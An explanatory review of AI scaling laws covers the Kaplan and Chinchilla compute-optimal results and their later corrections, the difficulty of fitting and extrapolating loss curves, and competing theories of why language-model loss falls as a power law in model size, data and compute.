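# AI scaling: whether the rate of improvement from data and compute is surprising, and whether it has limits

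## What is scaled and what the fitted curves say

AI scaling is the practice of improving AI models by training them with more data and computing power. Companies that build large language models, the programs that read and write text, have organised much of their work around it since about 2020. Scaling relies on an empirical pattern in which a standard measure of a model's errors falls along a smooth curve as data and computing power increase. Researchers can estimate that curve from small training runs before they pay for a large one. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts this pattern among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. The fitted curves are called scaling laws, although they summarise measurements and are not laws in the physicist's sense.

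People disagree about whether it is surprising that AI models improve as fast as they do, and about whether that improvement has limits, since text and computing power both cost money and are in finite supply. Making progress on either question requires a fairly exact idea of what goes into a training run and what comes out.

### The inputs and the measure

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The model reads a large body of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. After each batch of text, a procedure called the optimizer shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. A pretraining run can mostly be described by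 N, the number of parameters (the model's size), and D, the number of tokens the model reads.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For models of the standard type, C ≈ 6ND. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The blogger dynomight points out in *First principles on AI scaling* that choosing N and D also fixes C. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade model size against the amount of text.

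The loss, or cross-entropy, measures a model's errors on text outside its training data. Each token's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it in advance. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over the whole text, so lower is better. Some papers call it log-perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, which means that the model's uncertainty is on average equal to that of a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens.

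Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. This makes it hard to compare losses across developers, who train on different datasets and, as dynomight complains, often do not publish their losses.

### How the regularity came to light

Researchers observed power-law scaling before the present kind of language model existed. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, traces the observation back at least to 2001, when Banko and Brill found that the average error on a word-choice task fell as a power law as they enlarged the training set. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If doubling the data removes a tenth of the error, the next doubling removes a tenth of what is left. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.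 Amodei and colleagues saw the same pattern in speech recognition in 2016.

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu varied the size of the training set in four fields (machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition) and found that error fell as a power law in each. Better model designs lowered the line on a log-log plot but did not seem to change its slope.

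Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how the loss of transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, changed with model size, dataset size and compute in turn. The loss followed a power law in all three. Activeloop's *Scaling Laws in LLM Training*, a course summary of the paper, reports that some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. By the middle of the same year, OpenAI had built GPT-3 with 175 billion.

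Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to work out how a developer should divide additional compute between model size and data to reach the lowest loss, which the field now calls compute-optimal training. They concluded that N should grow as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The large models of the next two years had similarly little training data for their size. GPT-3 was trained on about two tokens per parameter, and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on only about one.

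DeepMind then revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). The team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways: varying the number of tokens at fixed model sizes, varying the model size at fixed compute budgets, and fitting one formula to the losses of all the runs. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion). Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Gopher according to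 *EfficientLLM* (2025). It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test for language models.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song traced much of the gap between the two studies to how Kaplan's group had counted parameters. The group left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. These tables make up a large share of a small model, so leaving them out distorts the curve at the sizes the group studied. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at those sizes and without embedding parameters, they got exponents close to Kaplan's. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still attributes the Kaplan group's error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs instead of from finished ones.

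In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then corrected three factors behind it. These were the compute counted for the network's last layer, the tuning of the optimizer at each model size, and the warmup, an opening stretch of training in which the parameters are changed only in small steps. Kaplan used the same warmup length for every model, which was too long for the small ones and made them seem to need more text than they did. With these corrections, the result agreed very closely with that of Hoffmann's group. Because Porian and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured how the exponent changed, their account deserves more weight than the older one.

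The corrected advice has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed it. The recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, ignoring the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which is one reason developers now often train on far more text than the rule recommends.

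### The loss formula

Hoffmann's third method produced the formula on which most later discussion relies:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after it has read D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain even for an ideal reader with unlimited practice because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size. The coefficient A sets its height, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. The third term is the extra loss from the finite amount of text, with its own coefficient B and exponent β. The second and third terms make up the reducible loss, the part a developer can lower. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the second term vanishes but the third stays the same, so no model, however large, can remove the loss caused by limited text.

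It is a little odd that such a simple formula works. The two inputs do not even interact in it, and dynomight calls it "insane that this equation exists". There are several competing theories of why curves of this kind are power laws.

The best-checked values for the five constants come from a replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. Their constants differ from the original paper's in ways that matter. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the constants.

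| | Besiroglu and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 | 406.4 |
| α | 0.3478 | 0.3392 |
| B | 2085.43 | 410.7 |
| β | 0.3658 | 0.2849 |
| Exponent for compute, αβ/(α+β) | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| Reducible loss left after ten times the compute | 66% | 70% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 49 times | 88 times |

For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the replication's constants give 0.082 for the model term and 0.075 for the data term. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of 1.974. For Gopher, the same constants give 0.050 and 0.132. Gopher's larger size made its model term smaller, but nearly three quarters of its reducible loss came from too little text. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 14 percent lower than Gopher's, slightly more than the reduction a well-divided run gets from doubling its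 compute.

### What ten times the compute buys

The best division of a budget follows from the formula with a little calculus. The developer wants to make A/N^α + B/D^β as small as possible while 6ND stays equal to C. Suppose that N rises by one percent and D falls by one percent, which leaves the compute unchanged. The model term then shrinks by α percent of itself and the data term grows by β percent of itself. At the best point such a swap gains nothing, so the two changes must cancel:

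α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives the best model size and the best amount of text:

N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), and D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β))

With the replication's constants, the two exponents are 0.513 and 0.487, close to the equal split that Hoffmann's group recommended. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the full solution is about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very near what DeepMind used.

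Now put these values back into the formula. The model term becomes proportional to 1/N^α, and therefore to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data term turns out to have exactly the same exponent, because each term contributes the other's share of the budget. The whole reducible loss therefore follows a single power law in compute:

L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), with αβ/(α+β) = 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 ≈ 0.178

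Because 10^(−0.178) is about 0.66, ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training data, removes about a third of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute (2^(1/0.178)), or a model seven times as large trained on nearly seven times as much text. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.02 for both the model-size and data exponents. If both were higher by that much, halving would take about 40 times the compute, and if both were lower, about 62 times.

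Increasing Chinchilla's compute budget tenfold would lower the total loss from 1.97 to about 1.92, and the perplexity from 7.2 to 6.8. These gains look small for such a large increase, but their significance depends on how a lower loss affects a model's abilities, which the formula doesn't describe.

### How a good fit can mislead

Researchers fit a curve of this kind by finding the constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) observe in *Ambiguous Fits* that the field has mostly treated this step as routine. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found little earlier work on how best to do it, so they fitted more than 1,000 laws to 485 published models. Weng devotes a section of her review to how tricky fitting can be. Of the more than 50 papers that *(Mis)Fitting* surveys, 45 describe their trend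 with a power law, and most leave out details that another team would need to reproduce it.

Hoffmann's group fitted the original Chinchilla formula with a program that starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result. The program averaged the misfit over the training runs when it should have summed it, which made the quantity to minimise so small that the search stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their reanalysis. The group also rounded β, the exponent on data, from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The resulting formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the group's two other methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla itself used about 20. The reported error margins were so narrow that,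 by Besiroglu's estimate, justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs, and the group probably had fewer than 500.

The replication can be criticised too. Besiroglu and colleagues read each loss from the colour of a dot in a figure, which limits the precision to about 0.01, and they excluded five outlying runs that used very little text for the size of the model. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reported errors in their data extraction. Still, the original team has acknowledged the fault in its search, and the corrected formula agrees with the two methods that did not depend on that search. The corrected constants are therefore better to use, though their third decimal place is unreliable.

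A subtler difficulty is choosing E, the loss floor, which no training run has ever reached. Only the reducible loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a researcher must subtract the floor before measuring the slope. A lower floor leaves more loss to remove and goes with a flatter slope, but over the range of the data this combination can look nearly the same as a higher floor with a steeper slope. For Chinchilla's own N and D, the two sets of constants in the table predict total losses within three percent of each other, yet the reducible part is 0.157 with the replication's constants and 0.227 with the original ones. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the replication's constants give a loss of 1.89 and the original constants give 1.80. The original prediction is below the replication's floor, so no model could achieve it if the replication's fit is correct.

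The problem persists even with better searching, so one faulty program does not fully explain it. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, fitted each with the standard procedure, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute they implied for the same target loss. Part of this spread comes from imperfect searching, since the standard fits missed the best possible match by 2 to 180 percent. But in a synthetic example where Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove that two fits were both within 1 percent of the best, the compute still differed by a factor of about 75. These factors are the extremes that the data allow and do not measure how far off a typical forecast is. They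 do show that widely different curves can fit the same data as well as a published one.

The range of the data decides how wide that family is, and a closer fit within that range does not reliably improve forecasts far outside it. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a modified formula, tests the Chinchilla form on a collection of runs named Farseer. The Chinchilla form accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in the losses it was fitted to, but its average error, on the paper's scale, rises from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 1.98 for larger amounts of data and 2.46 far outside the range. The modified formula cuts the error inside the range to 0.41, but far outside it the error is still 2.32. When the fit could use only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the modified formula did much better than the Chinchilla form, with an error of 1.57 against 9.82.

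Learning-rate schedules can distort the losses used to fit a scaling curve. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which the optimizer changes the parameters, and most developers lower it gradually over a run. The loss drops noticeably as the steps get smaller, so a reading from the middle of a long run, while the steps are still large, is worse than the final loss of a shorter run meant to end there. Mixing the two kinds of reading makes small amounts of text seem less useful than they are. Hoffmann's group suspected that this had misled Kaplan's group. Porian and colleagues found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential to the Chinchilla result, so the suspicion was probably wrong, but losses taken from unfinished runs can still mislead.

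The researcher Beren argues that clear scaling laws exist only between model size, the amount of data from one fixed distribution, and the loss on that same kind of data. People also apply the term to better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use, where more effort helps but, Beren says, there is no comparable law. Even the narrow laws depend on several conditions, including an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, an optimizer that keeps making progress, and text rich enough that there is always some rarer pattern left to learn. On this view, the curve is smooth because engineers have removed the obstacles, and a new obstacle at a larger scale could bend it.

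Extrapolating from fitted curves can still be useful. Chinchilla was an extrapolation to four times the parameters of the largest model in the study and nearly three times the text, and it performed as its makers had hoped. Lockwood writes in his notes on scaling laws that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments with 0.1 percent of its compute. These successes are significant evidence, but only for the range they tested, and even a close fit does not guarantee that a curve will hold further out. Developers have since scaled much further. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while the runs behind the Chinchilla formula stopped at half a trillion.

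### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from treating several questions as one. The easiest to answer is whether a trend exists. Different groups have found that loss falls steadily with more data and larger models, in several fields and over many orders of magnitude. This evidence hardly depends on which formula is fitted.

The shape of the trend is harder to settle. A power law above a constant floor fits the measurements well, but so do other curves. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents Kaplan's formula alongside Hoffmann's. Kaplan's has no floor, which implies that loss would go to zero with unlimited model size and data. Loss on real text can't reach zero, but omitting the floor made little visible difference over the range Kaplan's group studied. On any such curve, each tenfold increase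 in compute removes a smaller absolute amount of loss than the one before. These diminishing returns are part of the trend, so it would be a mistake to report them as a slowdown.

The exponent of 0.178 gives the fall in reducible loss for a given proportional increase in compute. The yearly rate of improvement also depends on how quickly budgets grow and hardware and training methods improve. If developers multiplied their compute by ten every year, the reducible loss would fall by a third each year. If the same increase took three years, the loss would fall by about 13 percent a year, on the same curve. Someone can therefore be right to expect the curve and still be astonished by how fast the industry has moved along it.

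The fits are least helpful for predicting where the trend ends. The constant E is the floor below which the loss cannot fall, but two fits to largely the same runs put it at 1.69 and 1.82. The loss could also stop falling well above that floor, because developers run out of text or money, or because the loss stops following the curve at a scale nobody has yet tried.

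## Why the curves follow a power law

The loss formula describes how the loss falls, but not why. Knowing why would make it easier to judge how far to trust the curve outside the measured range, and whether better data or better networks could make it steeper. Learning doesn't have to follow a power law. If each additional billion tokens removed the same share of the remaining reducible loss, that loss would fall exponentially, far faster than under a power law, and would soon be negligible.

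Theorists disagree about the cause. Most theories attribute it to the data. Text and images contain patterns that range from very common to very rare, and a model learns the common ones first. A newer group of theories attributes it to the network and how it trains, so almost any sufficiently rich data would give the same slow decline.

### Common skills before rare ones

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the simplest theory based on data in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as arithmetic for completing a sum or physics for continuing a conversation between two physicists, and that a model either has or lacks each one. They also suppose that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law, with the k-th most common skill useful in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1),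 where α is positive. Learning the common skills reduces the loss most, so a well-trained model learns the skills in order of frequency.

Suppose also that each prediction depends on only one skill, and that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. The reducible loss of a model with the n most common skills is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it lacks:

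L − E is proportional to the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k > n, which is approximately n^−α / α

With α = 0.5, the frequencies fall as k^−1.5 and the sum is about 2/√n. Dividing by the sum over all skills, about 2.61, gives the share of predictions that depend on a missing skill. That share is 7.7 percent after 100 skills, 3.8 percent after 400 and 1.9 percent after 1,600. Halving the loss takes four times as many skills, because the remaining ones are so rare.

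If every skill occupies the same number of parameters, a model four times as large holds four times as many skills and has half the reducible loss. The exponent for model size is therefore α, or 0.5 in this example. The exponent for data is different. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, and the n-th skill appears in a share of the text proportional to n^−1.5, then learning four times as many skills requires 4^1.5, or eight, times as much text. Halving the loss therefore takes eight times the data, which gives an exponent of one third. In general the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for size.

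Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism by training small networks on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to decide whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly once they had enough neurons or examples, and they learned the common subtasks earlier. The loss averaged over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted power laws. A smooth curve can therefore be the average of many abrupt steps, at least when the data is designed to have this structure.

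The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, an open family of models trained on the same text at different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell across several sizes. The theory can allow for this if several skills contribute to one prediction, but the simple derivation assumes that each prediction depends on only one. The team also automatically sorted predictions into candidate skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the slope the theory needs.

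The predicted relation between the two exponents is harder to reconcile with the data. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the exponent for model size is 0.348, which would imply a data exponent of 0.258. The fitted data exponent is 0.366, and the difference is well outside the margin of error. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-authored, offers a variant in which the model starts learning each skill only after finishing the one before. If every skill takes equally long, the exponents for model size and training time are the same, which agrees better with published results. Both versions need skill frequencies to fall faster than 1/k, the rate Zipf's law gives for words, because at 1/k the predicted exponent is zero.

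### The shape of the data

An older explanation is based on the geometry of the data. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one face vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle and the light. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a manifold, a curved surface inside a much larger space. The dimension of the surface, d, is the number of independent directions on it. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Sharma and Kaplan propose that a network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each.

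If the regions have side length s, covering the surface takes about s^−d of them, and the number of parameters N grows in proportion. A straight-line fit to a smooth function misses by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Writing s in terms of N gives

L − E is proportional to N^(−4/d)

The same exponent holds for cross-entropy. Halving the side of the regions reduces the loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times the parameters. When d is large, this modest gain in resolution requires a model many orders of magnitude larger, which would explain why the trend lasts so long. The dependence on d would also explain why different network designs have similar exponents on the same data, since they all work on the same surface.

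Sharma and Kaplan checked the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The exponents and measured dimensions matched the prediction closely. The evidence from language models was much weaker. The exponent then accepted for them, 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured inside a GPT-type model was at least 90. This does not contradict the theory, which gives only a lower bound on the exponent because a function with special structure is easier to learn. But such a loose bound predicts very little. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 widens the gap, because it implies a dimension of only 11 or 12.

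*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) connects the geometry to the dataset's spectrum, a list of the directions in which the data vary, ranked by how much variation each contains. In many natural datasets, the variation in the i-th direction is proportional to i^−(1+α). A simple linear model with P parameters can capture roughly the P largest directions and misses the rest. Adding up the missed variation is the same calculation as adding up the missing skills, so the loss falls as P^−α. The exponent for data is also α in this case, which fits the nearly equal Chinchilla exponents better than Michaud's relation does.

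Bahri and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from a less interesting power law, which appears when the model's size is fixed and data is plentiful. The remaining error from sampling then shrinks as 1/D, as in ordinary statistics, whatever the data look like. The small exponents of language models need another explanation. In experiments with images, switching datasets or adding noise to the pictures strongly changed the exponents, but merging categories into broader ones did not. This supports the idea that the structure of the inputs sets the exponent. Exponents also differ a good deal between fields. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in its models of molecules, both well above the values for text.

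The spectral theory also gives a reason to expect the trend to end. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved the case of a network with random inner features in which only the last layer learns. In this case, a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss. If the data vary equally in every direction, there is no scaling law. The law also breaks down once the model or the training set becomes larger than the number of hidden factors that generated the data, because the data then contain no further directions to learn. Nobody knows this number for human text, and Maloney and colleagues had seen no sign of the breakdown in experiments with language models. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, have since proved that one class of random features has the same exponent as the data, apart from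 a logarithmic correction.

All of these theories start from a power law in the data, which itself needs explaining. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives one from percolation theory, the study of how randomly linked points join into clusters. Near a critical density of links, the sizes of the clusters follow a power law. If a dataset consists of many separate clusters, they correspond to Michaud's skills. If one cluster dominates, the data resemble Sharma and Kaplan's manifold. The two accounts are therefore special cases of Brill's model. Brill tested the model on simulated data, and whether real text has this structure is an open question.

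### Predicting the exponent from language itself

So far, the theories are better at explaining why there is a power law than at predicting its exponent for text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) set out to calculate the exponent for scaling with data from two measurable properties of language.

One property is how quickly context makes the next token easier to predict. Even an ideal reader who sees only the previous n tokens is uncertain about the next one, and this uncertainty falls towards a floor as n^−γ. The other property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, which is as n^−κ for tokens a distance n apart (the paper calls this exponent β, but β has another meaning in the loss formula).

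A model can use a distant token only if its training text is large enough to reveal the connection. In a dataset of D tokens, random sampling produces apparent connections with a strength of about 1/√D. A real connection at distance n stands out only if n^−κ exceeds that noise. The greatest usable distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2κ)). Putting this distance into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives

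L − E is proportional to D^(−γ/(2κ))

In this account, more training text helps mainly by letting the model use context from further back. The formula assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance well. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, so the exponent depends somewhat on the architecture.

They measured the two properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each.

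| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, fall of uncertainty with context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| κ, fall of connection with distance | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent for data, γ/(2κ) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The predicted slopes matched the measured learning curves on both datasets. In a second, more demanding check, the team plotted a separate learning curve for each context length, then rescaled the curves using γ and κ alone. The curves fell almost on top of one another, as the theory requires. No other theory based on data has passed such a specific test on real text.

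However, the usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept contexts of more than 100,000. On WikiText, the connections between tokens follow one slope at short distances and another at longer ones, and the prediction uses only the short-distance slope. The team also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every possible context is impossible. They got consistent values from several kinds of model, which makes it less likely that γ reflects a peculiarity of transformers.

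Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. They point out that the data analysis, like the Kaplan group's, ignores the irreducible loss, which makes a curve look flatter than it is. The predicted exponents are indeed only about half the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.366. If the omission lowers both the predicted and measured exponents, they could agree with each other and still be too small.

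### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, asked whether the data must contain power laws for the scaling curves to follow one. They built a network of 8,192 points, joined by about 53,000 randomly placed links, and generated sequences by walking along the links, with every neighbouring point equally likely to come next. Nothing in these data follows a power law. The number of links per point clusters tightly around 13, and the correlation between two steps fades exponentially as they get further apart.

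Transformers with only two layers learned to predict the next point, and their loss still followed power laws. The mean exponents were 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. When fitted to the effect of more data, a power law had less than a twentieth of the squared error of an exponential curve. The results were much the same when the team repeated the experiment on a network with power laws built into its links.

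The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not contain one. This does not refute the theories based on data, because the exponents here are so different from those for language. Even the excess loss of a program that only counted the steps in the walk would fall as 1/D. Those theories are meant to explain why loss on language falls so much more slowly.

The same study then made the data more like language in stages, using small transformers throughout. The table gives the mean exponents.

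| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for model size halved as the text became richer, but the exponent for data barely changed across the four kinds of text. This is hard to explain if the statistics of the text determine the data exponent.

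The exponents also depended on the training recipe. The size exponent on real text was about 0.35 with a standard recipe for setting a network's initial values and learning rates, and about 0.5 with a newer one called maximal update parameterization. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and their models were tiny by commercial standards. If the result holds for large models, developers could change the exponent without changing the data.

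Their work also weakens an earlier result. Michaud and colleagues fitted the Pythia losses without a floor and found an exponent of 0.083, which seemed to match the skill frequencies. Including the floor nearly doubles the exponent, so the frequencies would no longer match it.

### Causes in the network and its training

If random walks can produce power laws, the cause may lie in how networks represent and learn things. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines three such mechanisms, which concern a network's width, depth and training time.

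A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. The network has to represent far more than m concepts, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping concepts interfere, which causes errors. In m dimensions, two random directions have a squared overlap of about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. According to Liu and Gore, the part of the loss due to limited width is proportional to 1/m for a wide range of data.

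A token's representation then passes through ℓ layers, where ℓ is the network's depth. Liu and Gore argue that most of these layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly cancel when added up, rather than carrying out successive steps of one long calculation. The squared error of an average of ℓ independent estimates falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers traced a smooth process in ever finer steps, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³, which does not match Liu and Gore's measurements.

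The explanation for the power law in training time involves softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Small differences between scores give nearly equal probabilities, while large ones give almost all the probability to one option. When the right answer is nearly certain, the network therefore has to make the differences very large. If s is their typical size, most cases are settled early in training, and the remaining error comes from cases where the two best options are almost tied. The share of cases still that close is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.

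Training increases s at a rate proportional to how steeply the loss falls as s grows, which is 1/s². If s grows at a rate of 1/s², then s³ grows in proportion to training time τ, and therefore

s is proportional to τ^(1/3), and the loss from this source is proportional to τ^(−1/3)

Eight times as much training halves this part of the loss. Progress is slow because each improvement weakens the signal that drives the next. The argument requires near-ties in the data, but it does not depend on how common different skills or words are.

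A transformer has many softmaxes, and Liu and colleagues investigated which ones matter for the power law. One produces the final probabilities, and others are part of attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens. In toy networks, a single softmax that had to become sharply concentrated was enough to produce the one-third law, wherever it was in the network. In the largest Pythia model, the raw scores of some attention components grew roughly as the cube root of training time, but those of the output did not. When the team trained a small model with a different objective that bypassed the output softmax, attention scores still grew and the one-third decline persisted. This is stronger evidence than a fitted loss curve because the team tested a suspected cause by removing it. The result also corrected an earlier paper from the same group, which had pointed to the output softmax.

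### Fixed exponents and adjustable coefficients

Liu and Gore put the mechanisms together in one formula. They take the amount of text as proportional to training time, since large models mostly read each token once:

L = E + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count grows as the cube of either one, so the two architectural terms together fall as N^(−1/3). Dividing compute equally between size and data then makes the whole reducible loss fall as C^(−1/6). Multiplying compute by ten therefore reduces the reducible loss to 68 percent of its previous value, very close to the 66 percent from the corrected Chinchilla fit.

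Liu and Gore call their hypothesis neural scaling universality, after the physicists' term for very different materials obeying the same exponents. All networks that share these mechanisms would have the same exponents, and changes to data or architecture would alter only the coefficients. This agrees with Baidu's early finding that better designs lowered the line without changing its slope. They also cite Muon, a newer optimizer that appears to speed up training by a constant factor and leave the exponent about the same.

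Lowering a curve's coefficient can still save a lot of compute. On a curve with exponent one sixth, lowering the coefficient by 10 percent has the same effect as using 1.9 times the compute, because (1/0.9)⁶ is about 1.9. Halving it has the same effect as using 64 times the compute. These factors are the same at every scale, whereas the advantage of a larger exponent grows with scale. If the exponent rose from one sixth to one fifth, halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 64, and reducing it to a quarter would take about 1,000 times instead of 4,100.

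The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive but limited. Liu and Gore fitted their formula to the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer runs with the exponents held at their theoretical values. It described the losses well, though other formulas might too. When they let the training-time exponent vary in four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They excluded runs with too little training, saying the formula holds only for large, well-trained models. They acknowledge that Pythia alone covers too narrow a range of sizes to settle the effects of width and depth.

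### What would decide between them

The theories differ clearly enough in their exponents for a comparison with measurements to be useful.

| Account | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Skills (Michaud and colleagues) | α | α/(α+1) |
| Manifold (Sharma and Kaplan; Bahri and colleagues) | about 4/d or more | about 4/d |
| Spectrum (Bahri and colleagues) | α | α |
| Language statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | no prediction | 0.14 to 0.19 on two datasets |
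| Universality (Liu and Gore) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The universal values come closest to the Chinchilla fit, and they don't require measuring the text. But the spectral account would fit almost as well if the spectrum of human text had an α of about 0.35. Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer were all trained on broad collections of human text, so their agreement could mean either that the network determines the exponent or that these collections have similar statistics.

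Changing the data can distinguish the two explanations. If the exponent depends on the statistics of the data, the same network should have different exponents on, say, computer code and children's stories, by amounts that can be calculated beforehand. Under universality, only the coefficients should change. Barkeshli and colleagues ran a similar test, and their results fit neither explanation. The exponent for model size changed with the data, contrary to universality, but the exponent for the amount of data was nearly constant at about 0.5, which is neither one third nor the value from Cagnetta's formula. Liu and Gore cite the study as support, and it does show that power laws can arise without power laws in the data. They could reasonably reply that the study's two-layer networks are too small to show the final exponents.

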